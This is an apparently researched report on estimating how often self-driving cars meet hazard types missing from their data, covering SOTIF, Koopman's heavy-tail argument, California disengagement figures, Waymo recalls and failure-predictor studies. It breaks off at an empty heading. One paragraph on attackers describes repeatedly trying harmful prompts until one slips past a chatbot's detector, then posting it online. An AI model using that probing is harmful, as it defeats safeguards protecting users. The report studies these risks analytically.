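*Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) instead fits a curve to the growth in coverage as recordings accumulate and extends it to a limit. It estimates that its data, 13,599 pairs of speeds at which road users entered and left a scene, are 81.52% complete. That figure covers only combinations of speeds, so a mattress on the road would affect it only by changing how fast people drove.

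### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for hazards that can arise even when no part of a car has broken, for example because its software cannot interpret a scene. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave hazardously, so a software update can change its class. The main goal is to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios.

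*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the process. Developers specify the conditions in which the car is meant to operate, analyse what could cause hazardous behaviour, and test the known hazardous scenarios. They then search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they modify the car. Otherwise they evaluate the residual risk, release the car and keep monitoring it for new problems.

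The developers must judge whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is "sufficiently small". The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but sets no numerical limit. A Good–Turing estimate could inform that judgement, though someone would still have to decide whether the estimated rate was low enough. If the 244 invented events were all cases of hazardous behaviour by the car, the estimate would be one new type of hazardous scenario every 13,000 miles.

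*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* finds that replacing conventional distance-based testing would require about ten times as many scenarios as developers could feasibly simulate.

### The heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Philip Koopman (2018) argues that finding and fixing surprises one by one may barely improve safety. He compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. The first three rows below give his figures or follow directly from them, and the next two apply the Good–Turing formula to his figures.

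| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | About 0 | About 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is new | About 0% | About 99% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

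In the heavy-tailed case, a billion miles of testing reveal only 1% of the kinds of surprise, so fixing every kind found removes only 1% of the risk. Both cars produce the same number of surprises in testing, but they differ in how often the surprises repeat, which the Good–Turing estimate measures.

Koopman leaves open how heavy the real tail is, and his slide on the subject puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to the SOTIF process. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios could cost too much, even for a car that handles all the known ones well.

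The calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each of the roughly 1,000 fixes also removed 49 similar kinds that nobody had seen, half the risk would disappear and surprises would be two million miles apart. Transfer from known hazards to unknown ones therefore matters most when the tail is heavy. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from recorded surprises to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but adds that cars also need a way to detect that they are facing a surprise.

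Developers could also learn from surprises that do no harm. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider monitoring a fleet closely and responding to each near miss before a similar case causes a loss. This would not work well if many cars met the same rare problem at once, because developers would have no time to learn from the first case.

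A third reply is that a car can be acceptably safe even if its developers haven't found every rare case. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman agrees that the question is whether they can catch enough of them. He doubts that training alone will catch enough in the foreseeable future, and notes that robotaxi companies already rely on remote human assistants for situations their cars cannot handle. These assistants can help only if the car detects that it needs them, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

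### Changing conditions, severity and attackers

Good–Turing and coupon-collector estimates both assume that future events will come from the same mix as past ones. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. The car can also change during testing. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate at which Waymo's and Cruise's test cars returned control to a human driver fell over two years of testing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that any software update may invalidate earlier experience.

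In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used a deliberately cautious method to calculate how many more test miles a self-driving car could need after moving to a new city. If a company starts out 90% confident that its car's rate of fatal accidents is at most a hundredth of the human rate, then after 69 million miles without a fatality it could claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If it were only 80% confident that a second city was no more dangerous for the car than the first, it would need about 170 million further fatality-free miles in the second city to make the same claim there.

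The formulas also assume that events are independent. A single storm might flood 20 streets and produce 20 reports in one day. Flooding would then look like a well-documented hazard, although the fleet had encountered only one storm.

The estimate is also weak because it gives every event equal weight. If events of unlisted types did ten times as much harm on average as the others, the 4.9% in the invented example would account for about a third of all harm. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which are the most important outcome but would probably be missing from a sample of a million tickets. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by its severity, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that has never occurred.

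Attackers pose a different problem because they look for gaps. Suppose 5% of the harmful prompts sent to a chatbot are of types missing from its detector's training examples. An attacker who keeps trying prompts until one succeeds has a much higher than 5% chance of ending up with one of those types. If the attacker then posts the prompt online, a type absent from the operator's records can become common within days.

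## What do disengagement and recall records show about hazards that driverless cars mishandle?

The Good–Turing estimate requires a count of how many times each type of hazard has occurred. Two sets of public records in the United States might supply these counts for self-driving cars. California publishes companies' reports of disengagements, in which a system under test hands over to a person, or a person takes over, because of a failure or a safety concern. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes companies' recall reports. The disengagement reports are numerous but too vague to show how often each type of hazard occurred. The recall reports from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describe a few hazards in detail, all of which human drivers know about.

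### California's disengagement reports

Every company with a California permit to test self-driving cars, with or without a safety driver, must report its disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields in each report. Eight hold simple facts, such as the date, the kind of road and whether the system or a person ended the automated driving. Only the ninth, which describes the cause of the disengagement, can identify the hazard, and the company writes it in its own words.

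California's latest disengagement reports cover more than 9 million test miles on public roads from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). They leave out simulations, private roads, other states and simpler driver-assistance systems. They also leave out all driving under a deployment permit, which Waymo holds for its driverless service, so a company's disengagement rate can exclude its most mature operations.

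Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* gives the DMV's totals for three companies.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

On these figures, Zoox's cars look three times as reliable as Waymo's and over 90 times as reliable as Nuro's. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The rate depends on the software, where a company tests and how readily its test drivers take over. Ward cites an analysis of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers initiated 80% of disengagements, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. A company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

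The same problem affects comparisons over time. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treats the decline as evidence that the cars are not ready for passengers. It may be right, but moving the tests to harder streets could also have lowered the average.

In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with counts of more specific events, and said it expected to finalise the rules that year. Companies would report system failures, crashes, police notices about traffic violations, and cars that become immobilised. They would also report hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher. The proposal defines hard braking as deceleration above 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second. Some of these requirements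 would also apply to driving under deployment permits.

A numerical threshold for hard braking gives companies less discretion over what to report, but a car brakes hard only when it reacts. A car that drove smoothly into a closed lane would not meet the threshold, so the incident would go unrecorded unless the car crashed, got stuck or attracted police attention.

### What the descriptions leave out

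Ward combined the 6,584 reports from 21 companies for 2023 and found only 312 different descriptions. Most companies follow their own templates. One template gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could apply to a fallen mattress, a faded road marking or almost anything else.

Wording like this hides new hazards and can also create false ones. If a test driver takes over once because of a cyclist and once because of a loose horse, the company may record both as incorrect predictions of another road user's movement. Two companies that encounter the same kind of debris may describe it so differently that it looks like two types. Applying the Good–Turing formula to these descriptions would mostly measure how varied each company's writing is. A company that used one stock sentence for everything would appear never to encounter a new hazard. The earlier worked example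 used Nuro's totals, but its breakdown into types had to be invented.

Ward used software to find ten recurring topics in the 312 descriptions, sorted the descriptions into eight groups by their mix of topics, and reviewed each group's most common words to name it. More than half of all reports (3,566) fell into a group for decisions that departed from expected safe behaviour. In 1,926 of these (29% of all reports), the stated cause was an incorrect prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

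This suggests that predicting other road users is a common weak point in the software, but it doesn't show which hazards the cars faced. A few heavily reused template sentences could also account for most of the 1,926 reports, because Ward sorted each distinct description once and then counted every report that used it.

Ward describes an attempt to turn reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios, but the reports were repetitive and often too sparse to reconstruct what had happened. These flaws also limit what a predictor could learn from the written reports alone. An earlier study found only one accident for every 178 disengagements, so most disengagements are at best indirect evidence of danger.

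### Waymo's recalls

Recall reports are more informative than disengagement reports because the company has to describe the defect, its consequences and the remedy. Waymo owns all the cars it recalls, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

| Hazard | Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
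| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for possibly impassable water but did not stop | Interim limits on where and in what weather the cars operate |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered the zones and drove through them at speed | Software update, completed in June 2026, and better handling of planned closures |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving in them | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
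| Police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer | Software update, completed in November 2026 |

A software release in August 2025 could make Waymo's cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. This affected separate features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its update gave waiting for the bus priority over getting out of the way.

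The Austin school district reported five more illegal school bus passes in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026, the district had documented 23, Education Week (2026) reported.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January. The software was uncertain enough to request help, and the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still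 out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to assess whether the update was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Incidents could still have become several times rarer, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the query.

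NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

**Freeway closures.** On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

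Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). From 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways because of "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

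The 13 cars in the April and May incidents failed on only three dates, seven of them on one day, so developers had fewer separate chances to learn than the number of cars suggests. When several cars fail on the same day, developers have no time to learn from the first case, as Koopman, Kane and Black warned.

**Police hand signals.** Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software apparently has to remember an instruction to wait as well as recognise the gesture, because the instruction still applies when the officer is out of sight.

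**Flooded roads.** A flood is a new mechanism of harm for a predictor trained only on collisions, but Waymo's software could already detect one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on 20 April 2026 an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These limits reduce the danger but don't improve the cars' judgment of water. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

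### Known hazards, mishandled

These hazards were all easy to foresee. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its signals, and signs and cones mark closed lanes so that drivers will recognise them. Waymo doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't measure exactly how far each incident was from it. But by November 2026, another closed lane on a Bay Area freeway was probably just a new instance of a hazard that Waymo had already tried to fix. The repeated failures are evidence of weak transfer between instances of a known type of hazard.

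Some of that weakness lay in the cars' decisions rather than in their recognition of danger. The flooded car had detected the water but did not respond properly. In the first school-bus fault, cars correctly slowed or stopped but then drove on, because a rule told them to get out of the bus's way. A better harm predictor would not by itself have fixed that rule. The freeway incidents are the clearest evidence of a recognition problem, since Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp closures, though it attributes some of the later failures to the wrong priorities.

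The recalls provide much less evidence about hazards that nobody had listed. The Austin violations came to light because cameras on the school buses filmed passing cars and the district reported the footage to the police. No comparable system monitors how the cars handle hazards that nobody expects. If a robotaxi drove too close to something strange without incident, there might be no citation or complaint, and engineers might not know what to search for in the car's own recordings. A lack of recalls for unlisted hazards could mean that such hazards are rare, that the cars handle them well, or that nobody notices the failures.

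The disengagement reports can't fill this gap either. The incidents in Austin and Phoenix happened outside California, and the driverless service had no safety driver on board to take over. Even if a car met a strange hazard during a supervised test in California, the report could contain only a stock description of it.

### The crash record

In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers reports that the company has more recently claimed 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo has an interest in both results, but the figures are compatible with the recalls.

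A crash rate averages over every mile driven, and rare hazards contribute little to it. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one involving floods, closed lanes or other unusual conditions. A robotaxi fleet that had five of each over the same distance would have 90% fewer crashes overall but five times as many in unusual conditions. (These numbers are invented.)

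Many of the failures recorded in recalls would not affect a crash rate, because the cars took a serious risk but caused no harm. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026, but a car that drives through roadworks at speed relies on nobody being in its path.

The choice of human benchmark also affects the comparison. Waymo says its benchmarks are statistically comparable, which requires human crashes from similar roads and conditions. Its cars now avoid some roads when flooding is likely, so a benchmark that included people driving through storms would make the cars look safer than they are. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including human freeway miles could make a fleet that stays off freeways look less safe than it is.

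Deaths are too rare to quickly compare the safety of driverless cars and human drivers. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate their safety as measured by deaths and injuries. The calculation for missing scenario types gives a similar answer. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

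That calculation assumes that the software stays the same, but an update can introduce a new fault. Waymo's cars had features for keeping out of school buses' way before August 2025, but the school-bus fault appeared only when an update changed how the software predicted other road users. No number of miles driven before that update could have revealed it.

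## Do predictors trained on past driving failures foresee new kinds of failure?

Companies' test cars record the seconds before each disengagement, and a harm predictor can be trained on these recordings. Such predictors can often warn of similar failures several seconds ahead. In simulation, a related kind of predictor also works on roads it was not trained on. There is much less evidence about new types of failure. One experiment removed whole kinds of traffic event from training, but its model predicted how risky the events felt to viewers, not whether anyone would crash.

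### Training on a test fleet's disengagements

California's disengagement reports include no sensor recordings, so *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) uses data from BMW's development cars, which had more than 2,600 disengagements in over six months of test drives. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, combines the predictor from that paper with two others.

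The cars drove on city streets and motorways around Munich, in sun, rain, fog and snow. Kuhn labelled the ten seconds of driving before each disengagement a failure. Kuhn then picked an equal number of ten-second stretches at random from undisturbed driving and labelled them successes. Kuhn cut each stretch into overlapping three-second windows, each with the same label as its stretch. A separate classifier for each kind of input learned to tell the failure windows from the success windows.

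| Input | What the classifier receives | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car state | Speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turning | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned path | The software's plans for the next three seconds of driving, updated ten times a second | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera | Changes between images taken one second apart | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | The average of the three scores | 89.1% | 0.956 |

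For the camera classifier, Kuhn took four greyscale images, one second apart, and calculated the difference between each image and the next. The three difference images highlight whatever has moved, such as a car cutting in, and leave unchanging areas mostly blank. Kuhn stored them as the colour channels of a single picture so they could go into a standard image network already trained on over a million ordinary photographs, and retrained only the network's last ten layers.

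Each classifier produces a failure score between 0 and 1 ten times a second. The combined predictor averages the three scores, so scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 would give 0.6. It then averages the combined scores from the last three seconds, which prevents a single odd reading from setting off a warning.

The combined predictor predicted over 86% of failures seven seconds before the disengagement, with a false alarm rate below 15%. But half of the test stretches ended in a disengagement, and on real roads so few do that most warnings would be false at this false alarm rate.

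Kuhn also tested two methods that need no recorded failures, so in principle either could respond to a new one. One compares the car's steering with that of a separately trained network and treats a large difference as a warning. The other trains five steering networks and measures how much they disagree. They reached AUROCs of only 0.578 and 0.635 on the BMW disengagements, compared with 0.917 for the camera classifier in the same comparison.

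### New instances from the same roads

Kuhn used 80% of the stretches for training and 10% for tuning, and kept the remaining 255 failures and 255 successes for the final test. The thesis does not mention separating the stretches by drive, route or cause of failure, so the training and test sets could contain different disengagements at the same junction. The results therefore measure performance on new instances, not specifically on new kinds of failure.

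Part of the accuracy probably comes from speed. The cars were slower on average before disengagements than in undisturbed driving, and the car-state classifier apparently learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. Cars in the successes it misclassified were moving about half as fast, on average, as cars in the ones it classified correctly. Cars in the disengagements it missed were moving over 50% faster than cars in the ones it caught.

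The classifier could be using low speed as a shortcut. Crowded junctions slow cars down and also cause disengagements, so low speed and disengagements go together in this dataset, but a car driving fast into a closed motorway lane is in more danger than a slow one. Removing speed from the inputs lowered accuracy by only about 4%, so the classifier also used other evidence. However, acceleration and steering can also indicate that a car is in slow city traffic.

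The long warning time also suggests that the predictor recognises difficult places as well as developing failures. It catches 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, when a car travelling at 50 km/h is still almost 100 metres away. Kuhn points out that some failures have effectively random causes, such as a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road, and that the surroundings can only indicate how likely such an event is. A stricter test would pair each disengagement with an uneventful trip through the same junction at a similar speed.

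### Signs that the driving software is struggling

A predictor that uses the planned path may transfer better to new types of hazard, because the path reflects how the driving software responds to a hazard rather than what the hazard looks like. In undisturbed driving, successive plans mostly overlap. Before a disengagement they often conflict, for example when the software repeatedly plans a lane change that the car never makes. On Kuhn's measure of how much a planned path bends, paths averaged about 25° in successful stretches and over 45° in the last four seconds before a disengagement. If a fallen mattress made the software switch between passing on the left and passing on the right, the predictor might give a warning even if its training data included no mattresses.

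A predictor trained on past driving failures can foresee a new kind only if the hazard disturbs the driving software's plans. Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed after failing to recognise them, and their planned paths may have been smooth.

Kuhn describes a similar limit. The disengagement predictor can detect some novel failures from irregularities in the car's motion, but these may appear too late if the driving system doesn't detect that it has entered a new environment. Kuhn therefore recommends adding a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), the university's announcement of the earlier work, describes a stricter limit and says the system can recognise and predict such situations only if they have occurred before. Kuhn's experiments did not hold out one type of disengagement from training, which would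 help settle the question.

Another experiment in the thesis gives some indirect evidence. Kuhn trained a network to predict which pixels of a street image another network would label wrongly, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for part of the background. On average, this error predictor beat methods that use the labelling network's own uncertainty, but those methods did better on object classes with few training examples. Kuhn concludes that the error predictor can detect only errors whose visual patterns appeared in its training images, and that novel objects require an additional method.

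### Reading a driving policy from the inside

Some newer driving systems consist of a single network, called a driving policy, that turns camera images into a planned path or steering commands. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failures from the internal activations of three such policies as they drove in CARLA, a driving simulator. A moment counted as dangerous if the car would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds.

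The policies keep separate internal descriptions of other road users, the car's own motion and plan, and the map. The probe gives every item in these descriptions a score, using one set of weights for each of the three groups. It then combines the scores with this formula:

combined score = log of the average of e^(item score)

The result lies between the ordinary average and the highest score. If nine items score 0 and one scores 5, their average is 0.5, but the formula gives about 2.8. A single pedestrian on a collision course can therefore trigger the alarm even when everything else in the scene is harmless.

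Liang and colleagues trained the probes on 132 routes and tested them on three other sets of routes. The table gives AUROC for individual moments, then the share of failures that the probe caught in the two seconds beforehand. The threshold for catching a failure was set to allow false alarms at 5% of safe moments, and the share counts only the first failure on each route.

| Test routes | DriveTransformer | UniAD | VAD |
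|---|---|---|---|
| 44 routes from the original collection | 0.833, 49.7% | 0.868, 72.5% | 0.853, 71.3% |
| 220 newly released routes | 0.807, 68.1% | 0.864, 70.5% | 0.923, 79.3% |
| 20 routes from a second benchmark, CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | 0.769, 73.7% | 0.829, 44.4% | 0.878, 76.5% |

The probes' scores fell only slightly on the newly released routes, and some rose. Results on the second benchmark were more mixed, but it had at most 20 failures to catch, so catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught by at least five percentage points.

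These figures use a separate threshold for each set of routes. Liang and colleagues also tested the probes with the thresholds chosen on the original routes. False alarm rates were 2.7% to 6.4%. The probes caught 69% to 72% of failures on the newly released routes and 50% to 68% on the second benchmark. The thresholds transferred much better than those of the jailbreak detectors that raised far more false alarms on real users' prompts.

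The new routes are new sources, because the categories of failure were the same in training and testing. The same simulator generated the training routes and the new ones, so they are fairly similar, and real streets would be a harder test.

The DriveTransformer probe relies heavily on the policy's information about its own motion and plan. Deleting this information reduced the share of failures caught on the newly released routes from 68.1% to 41.1%, while deleting the information about other road users reduced it only to 63.1%. Like Kuhn's path classifier, the probe may therefore respond to some new types of hazard if they affect the policy's plans in a familiar way.

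One way to check this is to leave one type of failure out of training, such as collisions with static objects, and see whether the probe can still predict it. Liang and colleagues sorted the failures into collisions with moving road users, collisions with static objects, and violations of rules or the route, but they trained on all three groups. Training on these labels as well as the general failure label raised the share of failures caught on the original test routes from 42.4% to 49.7% for DriveTransformer.

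Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, used an even more general signal. They covered parts of the images from a car's six cameras to find which regions a policy's planned path depended on. They then measured how concentrated those regions were overall, how tightly they clustered within each camera's view, and how unevenly they were spread across the cameras. A policy that relies on one small part of the scene may be more likely to plan a bad path.

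A simple model using only these three numbers predicted whether the planned path would hit something with an AUROC of 0.77, averaged over three policies. It also averaged 0.77 when fitted on 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest. Similar statistics about the number and layout of objects in the scene reached only 0.55 to 0.64, so the signal is not just a measure of how busy the road is. The three numbers contain no direct information about what a hazard looks like, which might help the model transfer to new types. However, the held-out scenes came from the same dataset, so the test covered new instances and doesn't show whether the model transfers to new types of hazard.

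### Predicting crashes from dashcam video

Accident anticipation models predict crashes from dashcam video, whether a person or software is driving. Their warnings usually come much later than Kuhn's. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* trains a model to match a target risk score that stays at 0 until two seconds before a crash and then rises towards 1, reaching about 0.82 one second before impact. The model also learns to give a higher score to the later of two clips from the same approach to a crash.

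On CAP, a large collection of crash videos, the model scored 0.887 at the moment of impact on a version of AUROC that considers only false alarm rates up to 10%. Guessing would score about 0.05. The model's score was 0.775 half a second before impact, 0.465 one second before and 0.201 one and a half seconds before. The training and test videos came from the same collection, so these figures are for new instances. They cannot be compared directly with Kuhn's accuracy figures, but the steep decline supports the suspicion that a predictor that works seven seconds ahead is partly recognising difficult places.

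*RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels only two frames of each crash video, the first as safe and the collision as dangerous. For the frames in between, the model's score for each frame is the training target for the frame before it, which spreads the danger signal backwards from the crash. Training also penalises the model if its score falls as the crash approaches.

Both methods assume that visible signs of danger grow stronger over time, as when a vehicle looks larger and larger before impact. A fallen mattress also looks larger as the car approaches, but a model trained mostly on crashes with vehicles could have learned to respond to the appearance of vehicles rather than to the increase in size.

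As described earlier, the progressive-risk model held up well on outside collections, and Nexar's openly released model held up less well. Those tests showed how the models handled videos from new sources. Outside collections can also contain types of crash that are rare or absent in the training videos, but an overall score doesn't show how a model did on those crashes.

CAP would suit a test on unseen types of accident. Zou and colleagues count 11,727 videos in 58 accident categories, so researchers could leave each category out of training in turn and test on it. The main experiments in both studies used all the categories for training. The closest result is that the Nexar crash predictor had a lower warning rate for animals than for pedestrians, but animals did appear, though rarely, in its training videos.

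### Leaving out a whole kind of event

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) removed whole kinds of event from training. They scripted 105 motorway events of four kinds and showed them as videos to 2,164 people, who imagined riding in the automated car. After each six-second clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

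From these ratings the team reconstructed a continuous curve of felt risk for each event. They assumed that felt risk rises and falls around scripted moments such as the start of braking. They took the shape of these changes from a separate simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously. In a check on nine simulator events, the reconstructed curves differed from the continuous ratings by 0.29 points on average.

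A neural network then learned to predict the curve from 36 measures of motion, such as speeds, gaps and the braking needed to avoid a collision. To test transfer, He and colleagues trained it on three kinds of event and tested it on the fourth. They also tried adding up to ten events of the fourth kind to the training data. For comparison, they trained separate networks on a single kind, holding out one event at a time for testing. The table gives the median error on the ten-point scale.

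| Kind of event tested | None of this kind in training | Ten of this kind added | Trained on this kind only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| A car merges in front and brakes hard | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| A car in the next lane moves towards the automated car | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The automated car merges into traffic | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Errors on a kind of failure missing from training were 0.42 to 0.55, compared with a median of 0.28 across all four kinds for networks trained on a single kind. For individual kinds, the gap was large when the car ahead braked or the automated car merged. It was almost nothing when a car moved over from the next lane, because a network trained only on those events did nearly as badly.

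A single network trained on all four kinds had a median error of 0.45 on events left out of its training, which is within the range of errors for kinds missing from training. So some of the gap between 0.28 and the higher figures may come from using one network for several kinds of event rather than from the missing examples.

Adding ten events of the new kind reduced the median error by between 8% and 41%. The error fell most for cars that merge and then brake, ending up lower than that of the network trained only on such events. Examples of other kinds apparently helped once the network had a few of the right kind. But what the network learned did not always transfer to similar events. The merging events already included hard braking, yet the network still did poorly when the car ahead simply braked, and adding ten examples of this barely helped.

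The network can also get the shape of a curve right but its overall level wrong. He and colleagues attribute part of the loss to uncertainty about the baseline risk of an unfamiliar kind of event. When they grouped moments by level of felt risk, the average predictions for merging and braking cars were off by 0.97 points without examples of that kind of event, and by 0.09 points after ten were added. With a fixed warning threshold, an error of almost one point could cause many missed warnings or false alarms.

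Two hand-built formulas did much worse than the neural network, including one based on a general rule that might seem likely to transfer well. It scores risk by how much the car would have to change its velocity to avoid a collision. After the team adjusted the formulas to the training events, the formulas' mean errors on other events were 1.62 and 2.12, compared with 0.51 for the network trained on all four kinds of event. These errors measure how far predictions differ from the risk people feel. He and colleagues did not compare felt risk with actual risk, so a formula with large errors could still be a good guide to crashes.

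The experiment tests the network on new types of event, but the types are similar, since every event is a conflict between vehicles on a motorway and the danger is always a collision. The network also receives measures of motion directly instead of extracting them from images, so it can't rely on what a vehicle looks like. A fallen mattress might produce familiar values if the car's sensors detected it and measured its distance correctly, but a flooded road would not, because none of the network's inputs reflects the depth of water.

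## Can vision-language models spot road hazards that are on no list?

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, much of it from the web, and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. It may therefore recognise a hazard that is missing from the driving data. For example, a crash predictor trained only on collisions has no information about deep water, but the web has many photographs of stranded cars and warnings not to drive through floods. Tests so far suggest that vision-language models can help pick out unusual objects on the road but often misjudge how dangerous they are.

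### Two meanings of "never seen in training"

In *2COOOL*, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) suggest that broad knowledge from the web might let a model identify an unusual object on the road even if nobody had labelled one in a driving dataset. Detectors without that knowledge do badly on *CODA*, a set of 1,500 real driving scenes with unusual objects from more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall (the share of objects found) of at most 12.8%.

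A mattress on a motorway may be a type of hazard that is missing from a web-trained model's labelled driving examples. But if somebody has posted a similar clip online, the mattress may be only a new instance of something already in the model's wider training data. In an intermediate case, the model has trained on pictures of mattresses in bedrooms and written warnings about debris, but never on the two together. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies without access to the full training data.

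### The COOOL benchmark

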